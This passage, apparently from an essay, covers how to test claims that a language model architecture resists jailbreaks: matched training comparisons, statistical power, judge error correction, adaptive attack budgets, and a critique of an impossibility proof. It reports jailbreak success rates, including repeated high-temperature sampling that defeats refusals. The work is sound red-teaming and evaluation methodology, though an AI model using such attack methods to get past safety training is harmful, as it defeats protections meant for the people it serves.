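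Rando and colleagues explain why language models are harder to test than image classifiers were. Automated gradient attacks on image classifiers found worse cases than people could, so a model that survived them had passed a serious test. People still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, so surviving an automated attack means less. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. They recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, precisely defined problems. This approach suits claims about architecture well, and the mathematics tests of OpenAI's reasoning models are a good example.

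### What a matched comparison would involve

Even an excellent attack can't show that a model's architecture is the reason it resists. That takes a matched comparison.

Researchers can compare two architectures under the same training conditions on a small budget. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, for 20,000 steps, on the same type of processor. Each run took less than two hours.

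The models still weren't perfectly matched. The diffusion model had 162.7 million parameters, 31.6 percent more than the autoregressive one, partly because it needs extra parts to track how much of the text is masked. With equal training, the autoregressive model reached its best result at step 14,000 and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. A tester would therefore have to decide whether to compare them at the same step or each at its best.

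The settings for generating text differed too. In the most striking result, 93.4 percent of the diffusion model's stories began with a unique five words, compared with 3.3 percent of the autoregressive model's. Vicentino calls this difference architectural, but some of it may come from temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random as it rises. The diffusion model started at 1.2, while the autoregressive model used 0.8.

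The study didn't test safety, and its models were trained only on children's stories, which contain little information that a model should refuse to give. A similar study of safety would need broader training data and the same safety training for both models. But it isn't obvious what should count as the same training, because safety examples written for autoregressive models may not cover attacks specific to diffusion models. It would probably be fairest to report two comparisons, one with identical safety data and one in which each design gets the best safety training its developers can provide on an equal budget.

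The evidence should also cover several model sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models they had trained to classify short texts. The models came from the Pythia family, which share one basic design and the same training data. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) almost every time and the largest (about 12 billion) less than 20 percent of the time. Two architectures tested at different sizes could show a similar gap because of size alone. Researchers can't simply correct for size, because larger models aren't always harder to fool. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

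Several training runs are necessary because chance affects how robust a model turns out to be. According to *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's earlier post on this work, the random seed or exactly when training stopped could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The checkpoints it compared all came from the last 3 percent of training. The Mamba and Pythia comparison used only one model of each design, nearly matched in size and data, so chance could account for some of the difference between them.

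Model size also affects safety training. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each adversarial example, so a ranking of two architectures at one size might reverse at another. Their precaution of attacking only texts that a model had already classified correctly is worth copying, because it keeps errors caused by a lack of ability from being counted as a lack of robustness.

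### How many requests are enough?

Many safety tests are too small to support the conclusions people draw from them. In the small test of Gemini Diffusion, an attack succeeded on five of ten requests. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 percent confidence interval for that success rate runs from 19 to 81 percent. The Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for yes-or-no results in small tests, runs from 24 to 76 percent.

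Researchers often use a simpler formula based on the bell curve, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that its intervals miss the true rate too often in small tests. When no attack succeeds, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is exactly zero. By the exact method, zero successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent.

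Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. Suppose the true attack success rates are *p₁* and *p₂*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent requests needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 10 and 15 percent, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 requests per model. With one attempt per request, a test using JailbreakBench's 100 requests would detect this difference about 19 percent of the time, and a test using HarmBench's 400 would detect it about 57 percent of the time.

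Differences in the rate of rare failures are even harder to detect. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent takes about 4,670 requests per model, and that HarmBench would detect this difference only 18.7 percent of the time.

Testers can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same requests and comparing the results on each one, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. The reduction depends on how often the models fail on the same requests. If the other model also fails on every request the safer one fails on, their results differ on only 5 percent of requests, and about 150 requests are enough to distinguish a 10 percent failure rate from a 15 percent one. If their failures are unrelated, the number stays at about 680. In either case, ten rewordings of one request don't count as ten independent requests.

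A model may also refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 responses for 92.5 percent of requests. Using three responses per request raised the agreement to 95 percent. Some of the mismatches cancel out in an average, but they matter when someone wants to know which requests a model will refuse.

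Sending more requests to each model does not make up for testing too few models. With 680 requests per model, a tester can show that one particular model is safer than another. But if each architecture was trained only once, the comparison between architectures has a sample size of one on each side.

### Checking the judge

All these calculations assume that the judge labels responses correctly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human ratings of 6,642 responses to attacks on four models. When the researchers balanced the data so that half of the responses were harmful, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. That result exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the study included only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, and those are easy to judge.

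The judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the response, which is the most worrying finding for comparisons between architectures. On answers to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model. Using several judges didn't solve this, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. Errors also changed the ranking of attacks. In one case, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

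Testers can correct for a judge's errors if people label a sample of responses from each model, including some that the judge considered safe. The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues for the measured rate can be turned around to estimate the true one:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

As before, *t* and *f* are the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge counts as successes. In their example, the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60, but correcting with each system's own error rates gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 for both, so the apparent gap disappears. The correction becomes unreliable when *t* and *f* are close together, because small errors in estimating them then change the result a lot, and it can't work at all if the judge is no better than a coin flip.

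Someone should also check the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 "harmful" requests in one published set asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without being unsafe.

### A standard for each strength of claim

The required evidence should depend on what someone is claiming, so the table sets a separate standard for each strength of claim.

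| | Lower attack success in a test | The architecture is the cause | Guarantee by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exact models, versions and safety property | Range of sizes and training methods covered | Exact property and the inputs it covers |
| Threat model | What attackers know and can change, the same for both models | The same | Assumptions that others can check in the finished system |
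| Attacks | Adaptive attacks on both models, with equal budgets | The same, on every matched pair | Attempts to break the assumptions and the software |
| Comparison | Same requests, number of tries and judge, with human checks for each model | Also the same data, size and safety training, with several sizes and runs | None needed, but any loss of usefulness reported |
| Independent replication | Another team tests the released models | Another team trains its own models | Another team checks the proof and the implementation |

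A developer who hasn't tested a model against adaptive attacks can still make a narrower claim, such as "this model resists jailbreaks designed for autoregressive models", as long as they don't shorten it to "this model resists jailbreaks".

The attack budget should cover computing power, working hours and the number of tries. The number of tries can matter a lot. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 percent on this model. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with computing power, so a single success rate is only one point on a curve. Developers should publish the curve for both the old design and the new one.

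A fair test also compares the new architecture with an old one that has had the best safety training available. Mia and colleagues argue that a defence should get credit only for what it adds to the model's own safety training, and the same reasoning applies to an architecture.

Replication is much easier when developers release their models. Researchers who re-tested a group of defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

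The 2022 study of mixture-of-experts image classifiers comes fairly close to the standard for a causal claim, but it still lacks a close replication and a test with gradient-free attacks.

### Is this asking too much?

Nobody can say when an adaptive test is finished. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so a developer might reasonably complain that critics can always demand one more attack. The best answer is to state how much effort the test involves. If a model withstands 200 hours of attack by people who know its design, that result remains true even if someone breaks the model in the next hour. Testers should also confirm that their attack works on a model they know to be weak, since otherwise its failure may mean only that it doesn't work on any model.

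The computing required is a more serious difficulty. Three runs for each of two architectures, at the size Tice and colleagues used, would take about 120,000 hours of processor time before any testing. Small models need much less, and Howe and colleagues could compare sizes across three orders of magnitude because even tiny models can classify spam. But a result about spam doesn't establish anything about refusing dangerous requests. Developers who lack the computing for matched training can still report the difference they observed, but they shouldn't attribute it to the architecture.

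Some researchers would also object that a design can be worth having even if a determined attacker can still break it. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Halving attacks' average success rate may prevent half the damage if harm adds up incident by incident, as with spam or petty fraud. The average matters much less if one success is enough, as when someone wants instructions that can then be copied.

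Ordinary testing is also bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem, but an attacker would search for it on purpose. Results from ordinary tests and from deliberate attacks are both useful, provided the developer makes clear which kind the claim is about.

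### Can any finite set of safeguards stop every attack?

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt, whatever the architecture. If no system can be fully secure, demanding strong evidence of safety might seem pointless. NIST, where Vassilev works, publicised the argument in June 2026, after a journal had published it.

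The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true mathematical statements can't be proved from a given finite set of rules. It begins with an infinite set of forbidden prompts. Pick a number *n* and consider this statement about a prompt *x*:

every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement must be true for some forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A short program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first proof the checker accepts, and output the prompt that proof is about. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n* (about 20 bits if *n* is a million), plus a fixed amount for everything else. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that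 short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement.

The checker can't prove how long a program has to be to produce the prompt. Whether the prompt is harmful is a separate question, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about such programs. The proof also fails to rule out all finite safeguards, because it doesn't require the system to remain useful, and a safeguard that blocks every prompt is finite and stops every attack. The practical conclusion is still very plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, but better support comes from the ambiguity of language, which Vassilev also discusses, and from experiments in which defence after defence has failed.

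Even if the conclusion is right, some architectures could still be harder to attack than others, and successful attacks could still be hard to find. The proof gives no method for finding them. It also doesn't rule out narrower guarantees, such as those of a certified image classifier or CaMeL's control over an agent's actions, which don't depend on recognising every harmful prompt.

Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the safeguards, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. NIST quotes him as saying the goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. An architecture could help by making exploits harder to find, and testers could measure the improvement by recording how much effort it takes to break the old design and the new one.
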